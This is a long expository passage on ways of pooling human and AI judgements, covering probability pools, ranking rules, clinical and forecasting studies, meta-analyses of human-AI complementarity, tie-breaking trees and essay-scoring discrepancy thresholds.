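Overconfidence distorts a logarithmic pool much more than a linear one. Suppose three people each put the chance of a tumour at 20%, and an AI that is right 80% of the time puts it at 99%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 40% and the logarithmic pool gives 53%, so the AI's overconfidence is enough to push the logarithmic result above 50% even though all three people thought a tumour unlikely. If the AI had put the chance at 80%, the linear pool would have given 35% and the logarithmic pool 33%.

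Both the Bayesian model and the regression can correct an AI that always exaggerates its confidence to the same degree. If the AI's "99%" has proved right 80% of the time, multiplying its log-odds by 0.30 turns 99% into 80%, and a regression on those log-odds will find a similarly lower weight automatically. The regression can't correct an AI that says 99% on both common and rare cases but is right much less often on the rare ones, because the two kinds of case need different weights. If the AI reports the same confidence on every case, its confidence adds nothing to its vote. A new version of the AI may also exaggerate more or less than the version that judged the past cases.

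Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, looks at the factual questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a share of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), which the firm published three weeks earlier, reports 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's older GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

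Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It answered 11% of the rest wrongly and declined the others, which means about 5 wrong answers and 37 refusals per 100 questions, so 93% of the answers it gave were right. A model that also got 58% correct but answered half of the rest wrongly would be wrong on 21 questions in 100, and only 73% of its answers would be right. These are general-knowledge questions, and the measure does not record how confident the model was in each guess, so a panel would still have to test calibration on its own cases. The other judges can decide without an AI that declines, but they need an accurate confidence figure to know when to discount a guess.

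### Three rules for rankings

In the next example the letters stand for projects instead of reviewers. Three reviewers and an AI rank four projects from best to worst:

- First reviewer: A, B, C, D
- Second reviewer: A, C, B, D
- Third reviewer: B, C, D, A
- AI: B, C, D, A

Plurality gives one point to each judge's first choice and nothing to the rest. The Borda rule gives a project one point for every project ranked below it, so with four projects a first place earns 3 points and a last place 0. Reciprocal-rank scoring gives 1/r points for place r, so the four places earn 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25 points. Under each rule, the panel multiplies each judge's points by that judge's weight and adds up the results for each project.

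| Rule | A, reviewers only | B, reviewers only | C, reviewers only | D, reviewers only | B beats A if the AI's weight is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 2.25 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Borda | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Each reviewer has a weight of 1. Under reciprocal rank, an AI with weight w adds w points to B and 0.25w to A. B therefore wins if w is above about 0.56, because 0.75w then exceeds A's lead of 0.42. If the AI has a weight of 1, B wins by 2.83 to 2.5. Under plurality, the same weight only produces a tie. Under Borda, A and B were already tied without the AI, so any positive weight makes B the winner.

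The rules give different results because the third reviewer and the AI put A last. Plurality counts only first places, so these last places have no effect. Reciprocal rank gives them some weight, but the step from first to second place is worth twice as much as the two steps from second to fourth combined. Under Borda every step counts equally, so a last place lowers A's score a lot. If the funder can pay for two projects and the AI has a full vote, Borda selects B with 9 points and C with 7. A gets 6 and is left out, although two of the three reviewers ranked it first. Reciprocal rank selects B and A.

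Borda results can also depend on projects that nobody would fund. If D withdraws, the reviewers' tie disappears and A leads B by 4 points to 3. The AI then needs a weight above 0.5 to make B win. Reciprocal rank has the same weakness, and the AI's required weight rises from 0.56 to 0.75. Plurality is unaffected here, but it ignores everything below first place.

Rankings that record distances bring back the problem of scales. Karge and colleagues add up the judges' implausibility numbers for each diagnosis and choose the lowest total. In their example, one judge gives flu a 0 and a cold a 4, while two others each give flu a 3 and a cold a 0. The cold wins with a total of 4, against 6 for flu. If the first judge had given the cold a 7, flu would have won. A judge who habitually uses large numbers could therefore outvote two colleagues.

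### Doctors and language models on 2,133 cases

The largest test of reciprocal-rank scoring covered here is a medical study, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). It used 2,133 written case descriptions from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform on which doctors practise diagnosis. Nearly 3,700 physicians, most still in training, had given 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4, and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses in order.

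Before adding up any points, the researchers had to identify which answers named the same disease. They standardised spelling, plurals and abbreviations, then looked for an exact match in SNOMED CT, a medical terminology that lists synonyms under one code. They found one for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, they used a language model trained on medical texts to find the entry with the closest meaning. When they tested this method on diagnoses that already had an exact match, it gave the same code 99.4% of the time.

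Each diagnosis then received 1/r points from each judge, multiplied by the judge's weight. Every judge started with a weight of 1, which grew each time the judge got a case right, by the share of the group that got it wrong. In a group of five, a judge's weight rose by 0.8 if only that judge was right and stayed the same if everyone was. Unlike a log-odds weight, which reflects only accuracy, this weight also depends on whether a judge is right when others are wrong. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because most had seen too few cases for individual weights. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with different splits.

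Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one physician improved every model, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. For a group of physicians, adding either of the two best models helped more than adding another physician. Mixed groups usually did well even with equal weights.

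The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named the correct diagnosis, most often in first place, in 30 to 38% of the cases a model missed, or between a tenth and a fifth of all cases. Groups of five physicians named it in 55 to 65% of the cases a model missed. The models also named the correct diagnosis in 31 to 51% of the cases an individual physician missed.

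The large number of possible diagnoses made combining easier. SNOMED CT lists more than 83,000 disorders, so two judges who are both wrong can easily name different ones, while judges who are right name the same one. The correct diagnosis can therefore get the most points even if most of the group misses it. Two models had the same wrong first choice more often than a model and a physician did, so adding a physician to a model spread the errors across more diagnoses than adding another model did.

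The study probably overstates the gains a clinic would see. The platform's editors choose cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit for ordinary practice. The models always gave five diagnoses while a physician could give just one, which makes it easier for a physician to miss a disease. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. If a current model missed only 10% of such cases and physicians still diagnosed 35% of those correctly, they would correct the model on 3.5% of all cases. But the cases a better model still misses may also be harder for physicians, so the 30 to 38% may not apply to it.

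### Forecasts from people and models

Forecasters pooled probabilities long before language models existed, and they now pool the models' forecasts too. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes earlier work in which the median forecast of twelve language models was about as accurate as a human crowd's. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) write that the best AI forecasting systems are approaching the accuracy of superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. They compared ways of combining models on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Many of the leading models made very similar predictions, so adding another forecast from the same or a similar model helped little. The best combinations used accurate models whose forecasts differed, and Grok 4 was especially useful because its forecasts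 were less like the others'.

By the same reasoning, a weaker human forecaster can be worth combining with a strong model. Suppose two strong models each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The average of their forecasts has an error variance of 0.95. Replacing one model with a less accurate person, whose error variance is 1.69 but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.3 with the remaining model's, reduces the error variance of the average to 0.87. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about models and notes that a mixed system should be compared with superforecasters as well as ordinary crowds.

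People and models can also combine their forecasts by passing information to each other. Abels and Lenaerts cite Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), who found that language models forecast more accurately after seeing the median forecast of a human crowd. The survey also reports an experiment in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when it was instructed to be overconfident. In both cases, one side's final forecast already includes some of the other's, so averaging the two counts part of the evidence twice.

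A prediction market pools forecasts through trading. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, let people and algorithms bet on whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the study. The algorithms, which were not language models, had learned from the outcomes of 402 earlier repetitions, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics. Traders bought contracts on "will replicate" or "will not replicate", and the price served as the pooled probability. Under the pricing rule, each contract bought shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount. The market therefore works rather like a logarithmic pool in which traders give themselves more weight by buying more.

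On 30 new studies, the mixed markets generally matched or beat algorithm-only markets, except in marketing and education. Each field had only five studies, so one surprising outcome could change a field's result. Each algorithm had $500 to spend and each person $25 per study, and the researchers tuned other market settings to keep either side from dominating the price. Those settings partly determined how much each side's opinion counted, much as explicit weights do in the other pools.

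## When does the combined panel beat its best member?

With ideal weights and independent errors, the standard panel beats both its people and its AI. In experiments with real people, however, a person working with an AI has on average done worse than the better of the two alone.

### Two meta-analyses

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The combination scored 0.64 above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone.

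About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In these tasks, the combination fell short of its better member by 0.27. In tasks such as writing a text or making an image, it beat its better member by 0.19, but this could be chance because there were only 34 results.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with mattered more. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People alone spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly and reached 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than if they had always followed the AI. On pictures of birds, people alone got 81% and reached 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at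 a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

In more than 95% of the systems the meta-analysis covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. It therefore provides a lot of evidence about AI as an adviser and very little about votes, averages or pools. The shortfall of 0.23 shows that people often use an AI's advice badly, but their own judgements can still be useful. When Steyvers and colleagues and Zöller and colleagues used a formula to combine human and AI judgements, including the human judgements improved accuracy.

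These experiments are also old by the standards of AI. The same three researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new studies, extracts their results and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's findings as of October 2026 from 420 papers, all on generative AI. The combination beat people alone by 0.53. Only 54 experiments had also measured the AI alone, and in those the combination fell short of the better member by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. The 0.35 shortfall is larger than the one in the earlier meta-analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that the shortfall has grown.

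In the later analysis, experiments that gave people and the AI separate parts of a task had better results compared with both people alone and the better member. Dividing the task this way may help, but the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments differed in other ways. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the newest models.

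In a 2024 trial, physicians who could consult a language model scored well below the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, against 74% for physicians who could not consult it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

### Why no rule is safe on every set of cases

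An organisation would like to know that a rule will help before adopting it. But *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines complementarity as a comparison of errors on cases whose answers are known, so nobody can measure it until the answers are available. A rule that could never do harm would avoid this problem.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that for yes-or-no questions, almost no rule for combining judgements is guaranteed to be as accurate as even the least accurate judge on every possible set of cases. The theorem assumes two or more perfectly calibrated judges, who each give a probability of yes. A judge deciding alone says yes above 50% and no below. A rule turns everyone's probabilities into a yes or a no, and always gives the same answer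 for the same probabilities. Any rule that meets the standard must follow the same judge every time, except where another judge is completely certain.

Averaging the probabilities seems a sensible rule, but it fails on these 24 cases, which follow the construction in the proof:

| Cases | True answer | Person's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | 60% | 30% | 45% |
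| 2 | no | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 7 | no | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | yes | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | no | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 7 | no | 30% | 0% | 15% |

Both judges are calibrated. Each gives a 60% chance of yes to five cases, of which three are yes; 30% to ten cases, of which three are yes; and 0% to the other nine, of which none are yes. Either judge alone gets 19 of the 24 right. The average of their estimates never reaches 50%, so the averaging rule always answers no and gets 18 right.

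But the person's calibration describes all the cases to which they give 60%, taken together, so it doesn't show how often the answer is yes in the smaller group to which the AI gives 30%. Here, every case in that group is a yes. A panel with good records would notice this, answer yes whenever it saw that split, and get all 24 right. Without records, a panel couldn't safely do the same, because in some other sets of cases both judges are equally well calibrated and every such split is a no.

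This theorem describes the worst case, and averaging may work well on most real questions. A panel can justify averaging, or a better rule, if it knows that the judges' errors are independent, which the log-odds weights assume. It can also do so if it has a record of the judges' past answers and the correct ones, which the Bayesian model and the regression learn from. The theorem also applies only to counting right and wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. If a panel reports a probability and measures its squared error, the plain average is never worse than the worst judge.

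The exception for certainty suggests a practical arrangement in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. The second party must be really certain, because even a well-calibrated judge who is 95% confident is wrong in one such case in twenty, and those may be the cases on which the other judge disagrees.

### When overruling the AI pays

The theorem doesn't explain how some panels do beat their best member. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give conditions for one person and one AI. Human correction means that when the two disagree and the final decision follows the person, the AI is wrong more than half the time. Algorithmic correction means that when they disagree and the final decision follows the AI, the person is wrong more than half the time.

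Suppose the final decision never departs from an answer that both share. It then differs from the AI's answer only where the person prevails. Each time the person is right to prevail, the panel gains a correct answer that the AI alone would have missed, and each time the person is wrong, it loses one:

final accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of cases where the AI is rightly overruled − share where it is wrongly overruled

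The panel therefore beats the AI exactly when human correction holds, and by the same reasoning it beats the person exactly when algorithmic correction holds. Both conditions must hold for the panel to beat both members. If the AI is more accurate than the person, human correction is enough, since a panel that beats the AI must also beat the person.

Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions against seven clinical studies, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final diagnosis. The AIs were real in the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies and simulated in the other five. The last column, calculated from the researchers' counts, covers the cases in which clinicians kept their first answer even though the AI disagreed.

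| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final diagnosis | Overrulings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee scans (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Inflammatory lesions (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
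| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Algorithmic correction held in all seven studies, but human correction held only in the last three. Those were also the only three in which the final diagnoses were more accurate than both the clinicians' and the AI's. The clinicians in those studies were initially slightly more accurate than the AI, which fits the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis.

The assumption about shared answers did not hold in the X-ray study. Clinicians abandoned 16 correct answers that they and the AI had agreed on and replaced 10 wrong ones, for a net loss of 6 correct answers. Their final answers were still much better than both the AI's and their own initial ones, because they gained a net 36 correct answers by overruling the AI and a net 33 by giving way to it. Campagner and colleagues prove that a panel beats both its members exactly when each of these two gains is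 larger than the net loss on shared answers.

### The dominance trap

In all four studies where the combination failed, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that people come to rely on a strong AI and stop correcting its mistakes.

The four failed studies' own counts suggest that their clinicians were too stubborn rather than too deferential. When the clinicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85 to 91% of the time, so they had not stopped challenging the AI. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they still kept their answer 59 to 84% of the time. In the colorectal study, clinicians kept only 64% of their correct answers but just 23% of their wrong ones, and they gained overall. The clinicians in the failed studies had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which may have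 made them more stubborn.

The AI's lead in those four studies was also only 3 to 11 percentage points, so they can't show what happens beside a much stronger AI. Arithmetic gives some idea. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and the two judges' errors are independent:

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Disagreements in which the person is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 260 | 80 (31%) |
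| 97% | 218 | 24 (11%) |
| 99% | 206 | 8 (4%) |

The person disagrees with the 99% AI nearly as often as with the 90% one, but is hardly ever right when they do. To improve on the 99% AI, they would have to raise more of the 8 good objections than of the 198 bad ones. People who keep challenging a much better AI at their old rate will make the panel worse, even if the AI doesn't affect their confidence or effort. This version of the trap gets harder to escape as AI improves.

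Vaccaro and colleagues note, however, that people may be worth including even where the AI is more accurate on average, if they prevent rare but very serious errors. For example, a doctor might overrule the AI on four scans it had labelled clear, finding one tumour but ordering three needless biopsies. The panel would then get two fewer answers right than the AI alone, but the doctor may well be worth including.

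### Meehl's broken leg

The classic example of a person rightly overruling a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical with statistical prediction in a 1954 book. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then somebody learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would drop the formula's prediction, because the broken leg is decisive and the formula doesn't account for it. The formula could hardly have been fitted to do so, since very few of the past evenings in its data would have involved a broken leg.

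In the grant example, C's knowledge of the registry may be a broken-leg cue. If C has good grounds for being sure that the registry will refuse, C is close to the completely certain judge in Peng and colleagues' exception.

But people also see exceptions where there are none. In the knee study, radiologists kept disagreeing with the AI in 440 cases and were wrong in 238 of them. Meehl doubted that clinicians could generally beat a formula. In a later preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he cites a review of 136 studies, at most 5% of which found clinicians' informal predictions more accurate than statistical ones. Those studies compared clinicians with formulas but did not test the two together, so they don't rule out that a clinician could improve on a formula by intervening only occasionally and for a specific reason.

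Meehl's formula also had a fixed list of inputs. A current language model can take account of a broken leg if it's in the patient's notes, so the person's advantage now lies mainly in facts that nobody has written down or given to the AI. If C tells the AI what the registry's staff said and it still scores the proposal a 5, C's objection deserves less weight than before.

### What people can still add

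In theory, the most promising way for a panel to beat its best member is to combine information that its members don't share. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and reports the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both report it and they used separate evidence, the probability is 83%. A treatment that requires a probability above 50% would therefore be justified only by the two reports together.

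How much a person adds depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. In the main model of Amin and colleagues, a person who allows correctly for this overlap and has some information the AI lacks always improves on the AI, however good it is. But people tend to count the shared evidence twice, because they treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation even when both judgements are based on the same X-ray.

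This mistake limits how good the AI can be before involving the person makes decisions worse. In one version of the model, a person's own evidence is as informative as the base rate. If a quarter of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, the assisted person beats both the AI and an unassisted person until the AI has about 2.6 times as much information as the person. If two thirds overlaps, the assisted person beats both only while the AI has between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as much. If more than three quarters overlaps, the assisted person never beats both. These figures are mathematical results, not experimental ones, but they fit the finding that formulas often make better use of human judgements than the people themselves do after seeing the AI's answer.

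Attempts to help people use what only they know have had limited success. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) tested prompts that asked people to think about facts the model did not have. The prompts changed how people combined those facts with the model's output, but had mixed effects on accuracy. An organisation can check whether people have anything to add to an algorithm. Peng and colleagues mention a method that finds groups of cases the algorithm can't tell apart. If people's judgements predict the answers within such a group, the people must be using something the algorithm has missed.

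Even without private information, people can add accuracy if they make different mistakes from the AI. The evidence for this is stronger because it comes from tests with known answers, such as the one in which physicians caught many of the diagnoses that language models had missed. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a limit on the correlation between two judges' errors. Above that limit, no rule based on the judges' answers and confidence can beat the better judge. Their simple formula for the limit is accurate only for judges who do little better than guessing, so a hospital couldn't use it to decide whether a good doctor will improve a good AI.

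The panel also benefits less from people making different mistakes from the AI as the AI improves. Once the AI's accuracy passes the 94.1% threshold, two people who agree on a different answer need more than their votes to justify overruling it, such as well-calibrated confidence or a reason that others can check.

The third possible contribution, judgement on cases unlike those in the AI's training data, has the least evidence behind it. People could plausibly cope better with a new disease or an unusual research project, since they can reason from general knowledge. But current language models have broad general knowledge too, and people also learn from familiar cases. Neither of the two reviewers who checked the unusual project that the "la Caixa" Foundation's AI wrongly flagged let it through. The 2024 meta-analysis did not compare familiar with unfamiliar cases.

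A hospital could collect this evidence itself by noting in advance whether each case looks unusual and recording each time a doctor overrules the AI. Suppose doctors are right in 65 of 100 overrulings on unusual cases and in 30 of 100 on ordinary ones. By Campagner and colleagues' condition, the hospital would then gain accuracy by letting doctors overrule the AI only on unusual cases.

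## Which simple rules settle a disagreement?

A hospital with a long record of overrulings can work out when its doctors' judgement should override the AI's, but an organisation without such a record needs a simpler rule.

The simplest rule is an override, under which one party's judgement always replaces the other's, whatever the reasons. Decisions are then exactly as accurate as the party that prevails, and the other party's judgement has no effect. For one person and the AI from the standard panel, accuracy is 80% if the person always prevails and 90% if the AI does.

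An override also ignores disagreement as a sign that a decision is doubtful. These two judges are right 97.3% of the time when they agree, but the AI is right only 69% of the time when they disagree. Most of the doubtful decisions are therefore in the 26% of cases where they disagree.

### Alarms and vetoes

For a yes-or-no question, an organisation can act when either judge says yes, or only when both do. These rules affect missed tumours and false alarms differently, so we need two measures of each judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of tumours a judge catches, and specificity is the share of healthy scans a judge clears. Suppose the person has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the AI has 90% for both, and their errors are independent.

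If either judge can raise the alarm, the hospital misses a tumour only when both judges miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time, so sensitivity rises to 98%. But the hospital now clears a healthy scan only when both judges do, so specificity falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If both judges must flag a scan before the hospital acts, sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% and specificity is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%.

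For 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumour, the results are:

| Rule | Tumours found | Tumours missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person prevails | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| The AI prevails | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Either can raise the alarm | 98 | 2 | 171 |
| Both must agree | 72 | 28 | 9 |

Compared with following the AI, the alarm rule finds 8 more tumours but causes 81 more false alarms, so it is worth using only if missing a tumour is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. The agreement rule avoids 81 false alarms but misses 18 more tumours, so it is worth using only if a miss is less than 4.5 times as bad. Between those two thresholds, the hospital does better to follow the AI.

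Correlated errors can remove the benefit of an alarm rule. If the 10 tumours the AI misses are all among the 20 the person misses, the rule finds 90 tumours, the same number as the AI alone. The hospital still gets 171 false alarms if the two judges' false alarms overlap as often as before.

Both rules become more extreme as the panel grows. If the AI or any of three such people could raise the alarm, the hospital would find 99.9% of tumours but clear only 66% of healthy scans.

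In 1986 the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same choice in organisations. They called the agreement rule a hierarchy, because a proposal must pass every level, and the alarm rule a polyarchy, because any one approval is enough. Berger and colleagues cite later work that found hierarchies tend to stay with familiar options while polyarchies try more new ones. A funder that wants unusual projects might therefore let any single reviewer approve one, and accept that more projects will fail.

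### A second person breaks the tie

Under Berger and colleagues' tie-breaking rule, the hybrid confirmation tree, a second person decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree.

Let h be the accuracy of each person and m the accuracy of the AI, with independent errors. The final answer can be right in three ways, shown here with the standard panel's figures:

- The first person and the AI are both right: h × m = 0.72.
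- The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person is right: h × (1−m) × h = 0.064.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person is right: (1−h) × m × h = 0.144.

The total is 92.8%. The first person sees every case and the second sees only the disagreements, so the average number of people per case is:

1 + h(1−m) + (1−h)m = 1.26

The human majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If the hospital asks a third person only when the first two disagree, the vote takes an average of 2.32 people per case. The tree is more accurate and takes little more than half the work. For every 100 cases, the tree needs 26 more judgements than one person working alone and corrects about 13 decisions.

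The formulas also show when the tree stops being worthwhile. They simplify to:

accuracy of the tree = h² + 2h(1−h)m

accuracy of three people = h² + 2h(1−h)h

In both the tree and the human majority, two people who agree settle the matter, and a third judge decides when they split. In the tree, that judge is the AI, even though the second person speaks last. The tree is therefore more accurate than the human majority when the AI is more accurate than a person, and less accurate when the AI is less accurate than a person.

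The tree departs from the AI's answer only when two people agree on a different one, so it is more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is below 94.1% here. Above that level, the AI should outweigh two people who agree. With a perfect AI, the tree would still be wrong 4% of the time, because two people would sometimes make the same mistake and outvote it.

A longer tree does better. In this tree, the hospital asks a third person when two in a row disagree with the AI, and overrules the AI only if all three disagree with it. This is the best weighted vote for the standard panel, with people asked one at a time. It is right 94.4% of the time and needs 1.36 people per case on average.

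The third person helps even more when people share errors. For the three people who learned from the same textbook, whose votes have a correlation of 0.25, the short tree's accuracy drops to 89.6%, slightly below the AI's 90%, because two people who agree with each other are weaker evidence against the AI. The longer tree is still right 92.0% of the time and uses an average of 1.40 people per case.

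### Six tests of the tree

Berger and colleagues tested the short tree on six existing datasets in which people and an AI had judged the same cases separately.

| Question | Cases | People | AI | Gain over a majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mole a melanoma? (images taken through a dermoscope, a skin microscope) | 100 | 157 dermatologists | Image classifier | 10.4 points |
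| Is this mole a melanoma? (ordinary photographs) | 100 | 145 dermatologists | Image classifier | 8.5 points |
| Is this video a deepfake? | 54 | 132 online participants | Winner of a detection contest | 7.9 points |
| Will this defendant be rearrested within two years? | 1,000 | 400 online participants | Formula using age and past crimes | 2.3 points |
| Will this event happen? (Hybrid Forecasting Competition) | 52 | 111 online participants | Statistical forecasting model | 10.4 points |
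| Will this event happen? (ForecastBench) | 422 | 500 online participants | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 points |

For each case, the researchers tried the possible pairs of people, with the AI's judgement coming between theirs, and recorded how often the tree gave the right answer. The tree was more accurate than the majority of three people in every set and used 28 to 44% fewer human judgements. It was also more accurate than majorities of fifteen people. The researchers had chosen the AI's settings to suit the tree, but the gains hardly changed when they chose the settings on some cases and tested them on others.

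The AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six sets, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than the average person. The likely reason is that people make the same errors, as in the textbook example. In five of the six sets, two people's answers were more closely correlated with each other than a person's were with the AI's, so two people who outvoted the AI were often making the same mistake. When the researchers put the measured correlations into their model, it predicted that the tree would be more accurate than the human majority but less accurate than the AI in every set.

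An organisation free to let the AI decide would therefore have made fewer errors in all six cases by doing so. Berger and colleagues recommend the tree mainly for organisations that cannot do this, for instance because the law requires a person to confirm each decision. Under the tree, at least one person has always reached the final answer independently. Most of these AIs are several years old. A stronger AI would outperform the tree by more, because people who agree on a mistake can still outvote it.

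The researchers reassembled old answers for these tests, so the second person did not know there was a tie to break. In a working hospital, a doctor who gets only disputed scans will soon realise that they are disputed. The tree's formulas apply only if that doctor still judges each scan afresh, unlike the arbitrators in breast screening, who see the conflicting judgements. The first person must also judge without seeing the AI's answer, which is the main difference between the tree and AI advice.

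### Moving the AI's cut-off

Most AIs of this kind report a probability, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a yes. A lower cut-off catches more tumours but also flags more healthy scans. Changing a cut-off is easier than training a doctor to be exactly 10% more cautious, and Berger and colleagues use the cut-off to control the errors of the whole tree.

Suppose again that each person has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and that 100 of 1,000 scans show a tumour. The AI's figures at each cut-off are invented for the example.

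| AI's cut-off | Tumours the AI flags | Healthy scans the AI flags | Tumours the tree finds | The tree's false alarms | Second readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (flags everything) | 100% | 100% | 96 | 171 | 830 |
| Low | 98% | 25% | 95 | 50 | 291 |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 93 | 25 | 188 |
| High | 75% | 3% | 88 | 14 | 147 |
| One (flags nothing) | 0% | 0% | 64 | 9 | 170 |

At a cut-off of zero, the AI always votes for a tumour, so either person can flag one alone. Both people must agree when the cut-off is one, because the AI then never votes for a tumour. Cut-offs in between give the hospital other options. Moving from the middle to the low cut-off finds between two and three more tumours, but also causes about 24 more false alarms and 103 more second readings.

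A majority vote of three such people would find 90 tumours with 25 false alarms, and the hospital could do little to adjust it. In all six datasets, the tree had at least one cut-off at which it found more true cases and raised fewer false alarms than the human majority.

This tree can find at most 96 in 100 tumours, however low the cut-off, because two people who both miss a tumour always outvote the AI. To find more, a hospital would have to let the AI flag tumours by itself.

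### When two scores are too far apart

Scores rarely match exactly, so a rule for scores has to define how large a gap counts as a disagreement. A discrepancy threshold is the gap above which the organisation calls in another rater. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American non-profit that runs the GRE graduate admissions test, has used one with its essay-scoring program, e-rater.

More than 655,000 people took the GRE revised General Test in 2012, and each wrote two essays (ETS, *RD Connections 21*). *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) collects the studies behind the scoring. In the all-human procedure, two people scored each essay on a six-point scale, and ETS averaged their scores. If the two scores differed by more than one point, a third person read the essay, and ETS averaged the two closest scores.

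ETS introduced e-rater, which is much simpler than a language model, in 2008. It measures features such as grammar, word choice, organisation and development, and adds them up with weights fitted to essays that people had already scored.

ETS first used e-rater only as a check, and its score never counted toward the result. One person scored the essay, and if e-rater's score was within half a point, the person's score stood. Otherwise a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. If those differed by more than a point, a third person read it too. For example, if the first reader gave a 4 and e-rater's score was 4.3, the essay got a 4. If e-rater's score was 4.8 instead and the second reader gave a 5, the essay got 4.5.

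Half a point is a strict threshold for calling in a second human reader. In an early study of about 1,700 prospective students, e-rater and a human reader were within one point of each other on 93% of essays, so a one-point threshold would have sent few essays to a second human reader. With the half-point threshold, ETS expected 41% of essays on one task and 47% on the other to need a second human reader, which would still save more than half of the second readings.

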